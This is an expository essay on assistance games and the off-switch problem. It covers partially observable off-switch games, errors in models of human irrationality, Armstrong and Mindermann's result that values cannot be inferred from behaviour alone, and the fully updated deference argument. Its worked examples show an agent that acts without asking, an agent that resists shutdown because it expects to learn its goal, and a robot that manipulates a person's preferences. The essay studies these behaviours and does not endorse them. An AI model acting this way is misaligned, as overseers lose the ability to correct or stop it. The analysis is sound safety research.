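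In their post, Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how their robots fail. Most of the robots pause or wait for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the proposal that the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave call this behaviour "sufficiently corrigible" and ask for research on how far it extends. The confident Rob is an exception, because it makes the booking without asking.

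The commenter also thought that the damage comes from the robot being wrong about a person's errors, not from human irrationality itself, because a robot that knows exactly how she errs can allow for it. This is correct about Alice's average welfare. With the right prior and the right p, Rob books without asking only when that is better for her on average. But when Rob does so, Alice loses the chance to stop it if its calculations are mistaken.

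### When the agent sees what the person cannot

A person who reasons faultlessly may still refuse a good proposal because she lacks information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Russell co-wrote the paper, so this objection comes from the group that proposed the design.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

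| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, because she can't tell whether the code will work or crash her computer, and running it has an average payoff of −1. She should agree on version 2.0, so always asking has an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1, and modern code yields +5 or a refusal, which is worth 0, so the expected payoff is 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of strategies, so an assistant that shares her goals will sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational person.

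The assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, as in the original theorem, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference. In one construction, a single extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. An optimal strategy in which the assistant defers every time is guaranteed to exist only when it can pass on everything it has seen.

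Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that uses these strategies to avoid shutdown can be a concern even though it maximises the human's payoff, because the payoff function may leave out part of what the person wants. They also say they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

In this game, the agent's model of the human must also include what the person knows, so it can be wrong about that too. Suppose that in the file example she could see the type of code. If the assistant always asked, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2. An assistant that underestimates her keeps running legacy code without asking and gets 7/4, because it also runs that code on computers with version 2.0, where she would have said no. An agent with far more information than people have will often be right to discount their refusals, but it has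 to judge for itself when that is the case.

Nayebi's one-round result applies to an adapted version of this game, in which the agent is rewarded for waiting and so waits even when it knows more than the human.

### Mistaking people for teachers

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans wrote about the problem in a February 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the later work came from Berkeley, including *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which deals with robots that are wrong about the options a person was choosing from.

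Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, tested an assumption particularly important to assistance games, that people choose their actions partly to teach the robot, as in the paperclip example. They call such a person pedagogic, and a person who simply pursues her own goal literal. A robot can interpret people either way. Suppose it sees somebody keep to the pavement beside a lawn. If she is literal, this is weak evidence that walking on the grass is forbidden, since she might have taken the pavement anyway. If she is teaching, it is strong evidence, because she would have crossed the grass if that were allowed, to show the robot that it was.

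They proved a ranking that holds in any game where human and robot share a payoff. The best combination is a teacher with a robot that expects a teacher, followed by a teacher with a literal robot, then a literal person with a literal robot. The worst is a literal person with a robot that expects a teacher. The proof assumes only that the robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, and that a person who starts teaching a literal robot does no worse than before. If a designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet, it is safer to assume literal behaviour.

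They then checked this against data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either harmless or subtracted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants only had to score well. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. Simulated robots then tried to infer from the routes which colours were dangerous.

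As the theorem predicts, a robot that expected teachers did significantly worse with literal people than a literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though not by a statistically significant margin. The teaching model came from cognitive science, and earlier researchers had tuned it to these same participants.

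Part of the explanation is that people vary. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the participants whom the experimenters had asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teachers fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the results with real people, so the participants must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

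The robot did no better when it expected people to teach it, even with a good model of teaching. This is one small experiment in a very simple world, but it counts against one of the claimed advantages of assistance games over plain IRL.

### How far a small error spreads

No human model will be perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared robots that correctly modeled a simulated person's type of irrationality with robots that always modeled her as Boltzmann-rational. The wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid can see a reward at the bottom but not the one at the top, so she goes to the bottom. The Boltzmann robot infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although she never compared them.

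Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem is that, for any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose θ the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the maximum that the parameter range allows.

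Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording. In their illustration, people with a particular extreme θ put a billion times the expected weight on a tiny interval around the one action the robot happened to observe. Real people are unlikely to deviate in such a targeted way.

The encouraging theorem excludes them. It requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of θ, which roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises does not become attractive again later. Under that condition,

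average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

where the divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound on the error in θ.

Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in simulated grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their simulated people underestimated randomness, cared too little about later rewards, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. The team also recorded ten real players and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. In every case, the inferred reward was more accurate when the human model was more accurate.

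The experiments are less reassuring than they look. In the experiment with real players, Hong and colleagues varied the human model by mixing near-optimal play with an imitation of the players, so every improvement moved the model straight towards the players' actual behaviour. Researchers who refine a model of human behaviour have no guarantee that their changes will do the same. The unknown reward was also a single number in each task. The bound's concavity condition fails even in a simple navigation problem that the paper describes. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when this condition does not hold could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

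In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) applied a stricter test. They assumed unlimited data and asked which errors in the human model still let the robot infer a reward function with exactly the same optimal policies as the true one.

- A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error at all.
- The Boltzmann model tolerates any person who takes every action with some probability and takes the best action most often.
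- None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, or a wrong account of how actions change the world.

The Boltzmann result explains much of the experimental evidence. Random noise around the right choice does little harm, because the best action is still the most likely one. The short-sighted person in the grid regularly prefers the wrong action, so she falls outside the class for which the model is robust. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result on discounting, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely tell afterwards which one a person was using.

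The two papers appear to disagree about short-sighted people because they use different standards. Hong and colleagues found only gradual damage, while Skalse and Abate count any change in the optimal policies, however slight, as a failure. Skalse and Abate do expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies. They also use a stricter standard that requires the ranking of all policies to stay the same, which matters if the agent can't reach the best one. Under that standard, the only error allowed in the Boltzmann model is a wrong value of β.

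### Giving the agent several human models

The natural reply is to make the agent uncertain about its model of the human, as it already is about the objective. It could assign probabilities to several models and revise them as it watches people. This does help the agent interpret what people do. If it allows for short-sighted people, it will draw a weaker conclusion from the walk to the bottom of the grid.

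A broader prior over human models can make the agent less willing to ask. The value of asking Alice falls linearly as p rises, so in a one-round game only Rob's average estimate of p matters. In the middle row of the hotel table, Rob asks if he trusts Alice completely. If he instead allows a 3% chance that she is answering at random, his average estimate of her error rate rises to 1.5%, which is above the limit of 1.2%, and he books without asking.

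Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robot policies that are robust to a whole class of human behaviour. Preparing for the worst p in some range would not help in this case either, because a high p makes asking look worse without changing the value of booking. That kind of robustness protects against trusting people too much, but an agent is more likely to bypass the off switch when it trusts them too little.

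The agent could try to learn the right model over many rounds, but it can't tell from refusals alone whether Alice dislikes the hotels or keeps pressing the wrong button. In general, it can't separate a person's values from their errors by observing behaviour without further assumptions. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases from their behaviour on several similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Designers can also fit a human model to recorded behaviour, as a later project did with Minecraft players.

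A model that fits people's behaviour better may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave their robot a mixture of the teaching and literal models, which predicted people's routes much better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. Prediction means working out the action from a known goal, while the robot has to work out the goal from the action, and details that make a model more accurate at the first task can make it less accurate at the second. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach, which might mean simpler ones.

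According to Freedman and Gleave's post and the comments on it, wrong human models are also a serious problem for other ways of learning rewards. But in an assistance game, the human model also determines whether the agent accepts an order to stop. The commenter on the post describes this as a single level of corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the agent's beliefs about its objective but have no comparable way to correct the assumptions it uses to interpret their corrections.

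## Why values cannot be read off the behaviour of irrational people without assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent cannot separate what a person wants from how she goes wrong by observation alone, however much she is observed. Their argument is an objection to letting the agent learn its own human model by watching Alice in many situations, which designers might try if they don't trust any ready-made model.

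### Three kinds of ambiguity

IRL researchers already knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity does little harm, because doubling every reward, or raising them all by the same amount, doesn't change the best policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial in some ways. It matters more to an assistance-game agent, which averages over several candidate reward functions. A candidate whose rewards are 100 times too large will dominate the average, so designers have to put all the candidates on one scale.

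Another kind of ambiguity comes from observing a person in too few environments. Suppose the only road to Alice's office passes a bakery. Her route is equally consistent with loving the bakery, hating it or never having noticed it. An observer would learn more by watching her in a town with two roads. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and show that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number to remove it.

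That result assumes that Alice behaves optimally. If she might not, her behaviour is ambiguous in a third way. When she walks past the bakery even though a shorter road is open, she may like the bakery, or she may just take the first turning out of habit. Watching her in more towns does not resolve this, because both kinds of explanation could still account for everything she does.

### One dieter and six explanations

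Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner p is the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Applied to her own R, it produces her policy π, so p(R) = π. The paper assumes the observer already knows π completely, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her further would add nothing. The remaining task is to split π into p and R.

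Suppose Alice is on a diet. She buys vegetables and cooks them at home, but she eats cake whenever a colleague brings some to the office, and afterwards says she shouldn't have. All of the following pairs produce exactly this behaviour.

| Alice's planner | Alice's reward function | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but weak when a treat is within reach | Health matters more than cake | Help her avoid the cake |
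| Fully rational | She enjoys vegetables at home, cake at work and expressing regret | Bring more cake to the office |
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Help her do what she would have done anyway |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Get her to do something else |
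| The first planner in reverse | The first reward function with every sign flipped | Make her ill |

In the last row, the goal and the skill at pursuing it are both reversed, and the two reversals cancel out. A person who is bad at pursuing illness, in exactly the way that the first Alice is good at pursuing health, acts just as the first Alice does.

Asking Alice which row is right doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour, and every planner in the table already accounts for it.

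For any behaviour and any reward function, the general theorem says, some planner connects the two. The indifferent planner proves this, because it produces the observed behaviour from every reward function. Alice's diet is therefore also compatible with a reward function that values counting blades of grass. Ordinary IRL avoids this problem only by assuming a particular planner in advance, usually an optimal or Boltzmann-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

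### How much the agent could lose

Regret is the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. According to the theorem, every policy has some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

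A single choice between two options shows where the half comes from. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to pick an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. An agent that knows nothing about the reward function might make that mistake with either option. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, half the maximum, and no other way of choosing has a lower worst-case expected loss.

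One reviewer, in the NIPS reviews published with the paper in 2018, thought there was little new in this part and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put the emphasis elsewhere. The bound is also less alarming than it sounds, because it concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how probable that case is. Anyone who considers it absurd that Alice longs to be ill will give the last row of the table almost no weight. An agent could do the same if it had a good reason to prefer some pairs to others.

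### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many curves pass through the same data points, and they usually prefer the simplest. The standard way to formalise this preference is to measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A simplicity prior then halves a candidate's probability for every extra bit of program. "No free lunch" theorems rule out learning without assumptions, but in many learning problems a prior like this is a sufficient assumption.

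Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it is not enough here. The argument has four steps.

1. Any pair that fits Alice can generate her behaviour, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. Her behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
2. A program for her behaviour needs only a few more instructions to become one of the degenerate pairs in the table. It can wrap the behaviour in a planner that ignores rewards, or it can define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and add the instruction "take the maximum".
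3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few instructions too, so the sensible pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.

Writing K for complexity and c for a small constant, the first three steps amount to

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs also requires the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the minimum, which they call a conjecture and argue for informally. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of each of her errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has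 to include that difference, but the greedy pair can leave it out because it treats every bid as perfect.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to separate a person's values from their errors. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choice is rational in some classic gambles, and some change their minds after hearing the arguments. The way someone separates values from errors therefore reflects their own culture and history. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for separating the two and have not found one.

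Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner almost as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivial component. In a later talk, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as an example of the simplest explanations of human behaviour.

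### How strong the argument is

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language that encoded the sensible pair as "0", that pair would be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations listed above are short. Switching between two languages changes a pair's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The NIPS reviewer objected that the draft set no upper limit on the constant, and that with a large one, a pair could be "among the simplest" along with an enormous number of others. The version that defines a reasonable language still relies on intuition for how small the constant should be.

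The conjecture has weaker support than the theorems. The evidence about biases suggests that the sensible pair is complex, but Alice's behaviour is complex too, and the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than it needs to be to produce that behaviour. The shortest program for her behaviour might work by simulating something like desires, habits and temptations. In that case the sensible pair could be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs slightly more complex.

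Physics seems to face a similar problem. The simplest real theory of the universe is only slightly simpler than a theory in which the universe began as a void and its only law is a complete list of later events, yet physicists still find laws. The usual answer is that physicists can test their laws on new events, whereas the observer already predicts everything Alice does and still has to decide which parts are errors. That explains why better prediction won't identify her errors, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is the more complex one.

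A pair can also be nearly the simplest without being the one a learner would choose. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is only ten bits longer than another is about 1,000 times less probable. In any case, an assistance-game agent averages over all pairs instead of choosing one. The indifferent planner's zero rewards add nothing to that average, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs cancel each other if they are equally probable. A sensible pair with a small probability could therefore still determine what the agent does.

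But the explanation that Alice is sensible can be cancelled in the same way by its mirror image, in which her values are reversed and she always picks the worst option. This is the most robust part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the conjecture, and "take the largest number" seems no simpler than "take the smallest". In the original hotel example, asking Alice is worth 18 to her if she is sensible and −18 if she is the mirror image. Booking at once is worth 10 or −10. If Rob considers the two equally likely, then asking, booking and doing nothing are all worth zero on average, and he has no reason to consult her. Her answers can't change those odds because both versions of Alice would give the same answers.

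In practice nobody would build an agent with such a prior. A designer can rule out the mirror image simply by assuming that people tend to act in favour of what they want, but the theorems show that she does have to assume it.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they determine what counts as a mistake. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what somebody wanted and where she went wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people do reasonably well by their own standards excludes the mirror image of Alice, and assuming that they usually regret real mistakes favours the first row of the table over the second. Somebody who regarded Alice's regret as a polite ritual could reject the second assumption, and no observation of her would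 prove him wrong.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely combination of cards can beat. Bob bets very confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but the calculations use different information, so an observer who could read her reasoning like computer code could tell them apart. The observer would still have to identify correctly what each part of the code stood for, which is hard with a brain.

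Even a correct split between a person's values and her irrationality doesn't make the agent safe to leave in charge. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best serves an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. If it is sure that Alice values health and can't resist cake, it gains by managing her meals. It may gain even more by changing what she appears to want. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10, but the robot could give her a new craving that is very easy to satisfy. The change is worth 1,000 if the craving is what she really wants, which the robot thinks is 1% likely, and 5 otherwise. Its expected value is then 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15, so the robot does better by changing her than by leaving her alone.

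### Christiano's objection and Russell's reply

The theorems concern a learner that starts with almost no assumptions. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote an OpenAI post on learning from human preferences, had already made a more practical objection in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a researcher with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, who must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy" version because it removes all the difficulties of data and computation, but he considered it wide open.

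His main argument is that making a model of Alice more accurate, the usual way to improve it, is not enough for an assistant that is supposed to do better than she does. A perfectly accurate model predicts that she will eat cake whenever she does. That is good enough for imitating her, but to do better, the assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out, and only the model of her errors can provide this. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour, and he doubts that there is a principled substitute. If the brain is optimising anything, he thinks the most likely candidate is reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants an assistant to pursue for them.

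Christiano called the approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety. He thought simple error models were adequate in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted they would be adequate for designing a city or running a company.

According to a second-hand report, Russell has replied in conversation that the problem may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science may keep pace with AI. People would then always have an account of human values good enough for the machines of the day. This reply is most convincing as a plan for a limited period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. But the science may explain behaviour without identifying values. We could fully explain how Alice's brain leads her to the cake and still not know whether the craving or the diet is the mistake. Christiano thought that progress in the field was more likely to show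 that the problem was badly defined.

### Experiments that supply the assumptions

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built particular errors into their model of the human. Their simulated people can hold false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she must wait. She prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. On the thirtieth day, she switches to the $100 because she can now have it immediately.

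The test case is similar to the example of Alice's cake. A person walks through a small grid of streets containing two doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. A naive planner sets off for the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner expects that she would give in, so she takes a longer route. In one set of three walks, the person ends up with doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the longer route. A model that allows only random errors infers that she prefers doughnuts, while the model with hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

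Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgement of 50 people, of whom 54% (plus or minus 7 points) thought she preferred the café, a result compatible with an even split. In another experiment, participants had no information about the walker's earlier choices. Their explanations more often involved false beliefs, or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other, than temptation. The experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they can't show that either are right. Evans and colleagues judged the model by its agreement with people, and they list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

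Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing people's errors in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and used it to infer rewards. Because they knew of the impossibility result, they added assumptions, though weaker ones than a specific list of biases. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also either gave the learner the true rewards for some of the tasks or assumed that the person was close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

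The experiments tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people, including hyperbolic discounters and overconfident or short-sighted people, in grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The score is the reward an agent earns by planning with the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum.

| What the learner assumed about the person's planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67.0% |
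| It is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown, but the true rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is close to an experimental demonstration of the theorem. That version was the best at predicting what people would do. In new grids it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that assumed near-optimality. Its learned planner and reward function together fitted people's behaviour very well, but the reward function on its own was nearly useless. Choosing the version that predicted best would therefore have meant choosing the one with the least accurate estimate of what people wanted.

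Shah and colleagues were cautious about the good results because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated person was optimal, the learned planners scored about 87%, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98%. The exact algorithm did not model biases, yet it scored at least 96% with every noise-free person except the short-sighted one. Most of these people still eventually reached the best square, which revealed its location. With a person who made purely random errors, the same algorithm scored only 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in what is known about human biases.

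An observer with a correct model of a person's errors can learn more about her values from her behaviour than if she made no errors. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that almost every kind of irrationality it simulated was, at some level of severity, more informative than perfect rationality. If Alice makes no errors, for example, she always accepts both a hotel booking worth 20 to her and one worth 2, so her answers don't reveal which she prefers. If she makes Boltzmann errors, which are less likely when more is at stake, she accepts the first more often than the second, and the difference shows how much more she values it.

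In Chan, Critch and Dragan's driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under four different reward functions, so watching him removed about 0.3% of the robot's uncertainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and watching him removed half of the uncertainty. These gains require the robot to know how the driver goes wrong. They found that knowing the type of error without its exact severity was often enough, but that treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the robot worse off than if it had kept its prior. They simulated the people and gave each a single bias.

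Later work still replaces one assumption with another. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people as planners who search only part of the way ahead, act and then plan again, so an observer can still infer a person's goal from a failed attempt. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, study people who are still learning a task in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). They assume either that a person's average regret disappears over time or that she approaches Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that none is possible in other cases. The first assumption suits a beginner at chess better than a dieter. If Alice has eaten cake at work for 20 years and shows no sign of stopping, an observer who assumes that persistent errors fade will conclude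 that she wants to eat it.

### Whether language models already contain the assumptions

Large language models learn from text in which people often distinguish what they want from what they do, as when dieters regret eating cake. A model trained on this text can describe Alice as somebody who wants to lose weight and finds cake hard to resist. This sensible explanation takes only a few words in ordinary language, while the anti-greedy one takes a paragraph. The simplicity theorem depends on the choice of language, so a prior learned from human writing could favour the sensible pair even though a prior over computer programs would not.

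What people write about their mistakes is also behaviour, so the theorems still hold and the indifferent planner can account for this writing as it can for anything else people do. The text helps only if designers supply a normative assumption by deciding to treat people's descriptions of their own errors as evidence of error. That decision is reasonable and much easier than writing a theory of human irrationality by hand. It also applies beyond assistance games, since reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of the models' outputs, faces the same ambiguity.

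The objections to the method come from evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann collected for their conjecture. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and the values people report can change with the order of the questions. A model trained on everyone's writing therefore contains many incompatible ways of separating values from mistakes, and somebody has to choose among them. Even the most common way may be unreliable, because people tend to overlook their own biases, and psychologists identified many of the known ones only recently. This writing is likely to be most informative about errors like Alice's, which people notice and regret. It is less useful for running a company or designing a city, where Christiano expected simple error models to fail and where people may never find out which of their decisions were mistakes.

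## Why an agent that expects to learn our values may still refuse shutdown

If designers find assumptions that let an agent learn what people want by watching them, the agent may have a new reason to resist shutdown. It defers to people because they know its objective and it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can about that objective, it has no further reason to defer. An agent that expects to reach that point can plan for it, and may stop deferring early. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. The usual reference is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended the argument in public.

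### Hedge, shut down or learn first

The agent in Arbital's example gives equal probability to three possible goals, and no single outcome comes close to satisfying all of them. It starts to pursue the first goal, and its programmers move towards the shutdown button. The agent believes people know which goal is right, so it rules out the first and gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

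The article states the agent's choice in symbols, but an example with invented numbers is easier to follow. In this example, 1 is the best result the agent could achieve if it knew the right goal, and 0 is a worthless result.

| Option | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Commit to one of the two remaining goals | 0.5 |
| Split the effort between them | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let people act | 0.7 |
| Stay on, learn which goal is right, then act | 0.95 |

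If the agent commits to one goal, it succeeds half the time, and if it splits its effort, it half-achieves whichever goal is right. Its expected score is 0.5 either way. After a shutdown, people would pursue the right goal themselves. They would score only 0.7 because they are less capable than the agent, but that is still better than 0.5.

If the first three rows were the only options, the agent would want people to switch it off, and a longer list of possible goals would usually make it want this even more. With ten equally likely goals, committing to one would yield only 0.1, so people could be quite incompetent and still do better. They do need some competence, though, because if paperclips and staples were the only possible goals, an agent that filled half the universe with each would probably do better than people would, whichever one they wanted.

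The last row changes the agent's decision. In it, the agent avoids shutdown, studies people until it expects to pick the right goal 95% of the time, and then pursues that goal with its full ability. This beats shutting down by 0.25, so the agent will resist shutdown unless the resulting delay, damage and anything else that counts against the goal add up to more than 0.25. A longer list of goals makes hedging worse, but not learning, as long as the agent can still find the right one.

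The comparison also changes as the agent becomes more capable. If its capability doubled and people's stayed the same, their result would be worth only 0.35 on the new scale, and even a 50–50 split would be better than shutting down.

The off-switch theorem does not cover the last row. In the off-switch game, Rob can learn what Alice thinks of the hotel only by giving her the power to stop the booking. Here the agent can learn the same thing and keep the decision for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility as a limitation of their model.

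### Why the resistance can start before the learning

The agent calculates the 0.95 now, while it still considers the two goals equally likely. It only needs to know that it will probably learn which goal is right, and this gives it a reason to keep its ability to pursue either one.

Arbital puts this more generally. If we can predict that the agent would want to run things without human interference once it had seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent agent can predict this too and will behave as if it had already seen the evidence. The article suggests that reasoning at a high human level, or perhaps lower, would be enough for this.

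"As if it had already seen the evidence" is too strong for most decisions. The agent can't start making staples today because of something it may learn next year. It can act only on what all the likely answers have in common, and in this example staying switched on is useful under both answers. A half-informed agent might therefore ask many questions, avoid irreversible steps and seem as careful as the Berkeley researchers hoped, yet still resist being switched off.

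### Keeping the agent in doubt

Making the agent permanently unsure of its goal would not prevent this. An agent that can learn nothing more about its goal acts on the average of the candidate goals, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted, and that average is itself a fixed goal. For example, an agent that will always think it equally likely that its goal is to make paperclips or to make staples makes the same choices as one told that every paperclip and every staple is worth half a point, so it has the same reason to resist shutdown.

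*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a forum post, argues that researchers who rely on uncertainty should think about information instead. An agent can consider a million possible goals and still show no caution if it expects to learn nothing about which one is right. The post measures expected information gain by how far the agent expects its beliefs to move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its later beliefs and its present ones. A million equally likely goals contain about 20 bits of uncertainty, so the agent can't expect to ever learn more than that about its goal. According to the post, the expected gain falls towards zero fairly quickly as the agent acts.

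In a subtler version on Arbital, people know the right goal but the agent believes it can't learn the goal by watching them. This undermines the reason for shutting down, which was worth 0.7 because people would act on the right goal. If their actions are unrelated to which goal is right, they will pursue the right one only half the time, and shutdown is worth 0.35, less than an even split. If their actions are uninformative because they serve both goals well, the agent can probably do something similar, but better.

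The rules of the off-switch game avoid this difficulty. Rob can learn about Alice's preferences from her decision whether to switch him off, but only if he accepts that decision. An agent that watches people all day gets much of the same information without letting them switch it off.

### An agent that distrusts its own learning

People want the off switch because they suspect the agent will learn the wrong goal. Arbital suggests trying to give the agent the same suspicion, so that it would treat a shutdown attempt as evidence that acting on even its final, fully informed view of the goal would be worse than leaving matters to people.

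For example, using the numbers from the table, suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its learning is so faulty that it will end up with a worthless goal. Staying on is then worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Suppose also that people are ten times as likely to reach for the button if the learning is faulty. When they do, Bayes' rule raises the 5% to about 34%, and the value of staying on falls to about 0.62. Shutting down is worth 0.7, so the agent shuts down.

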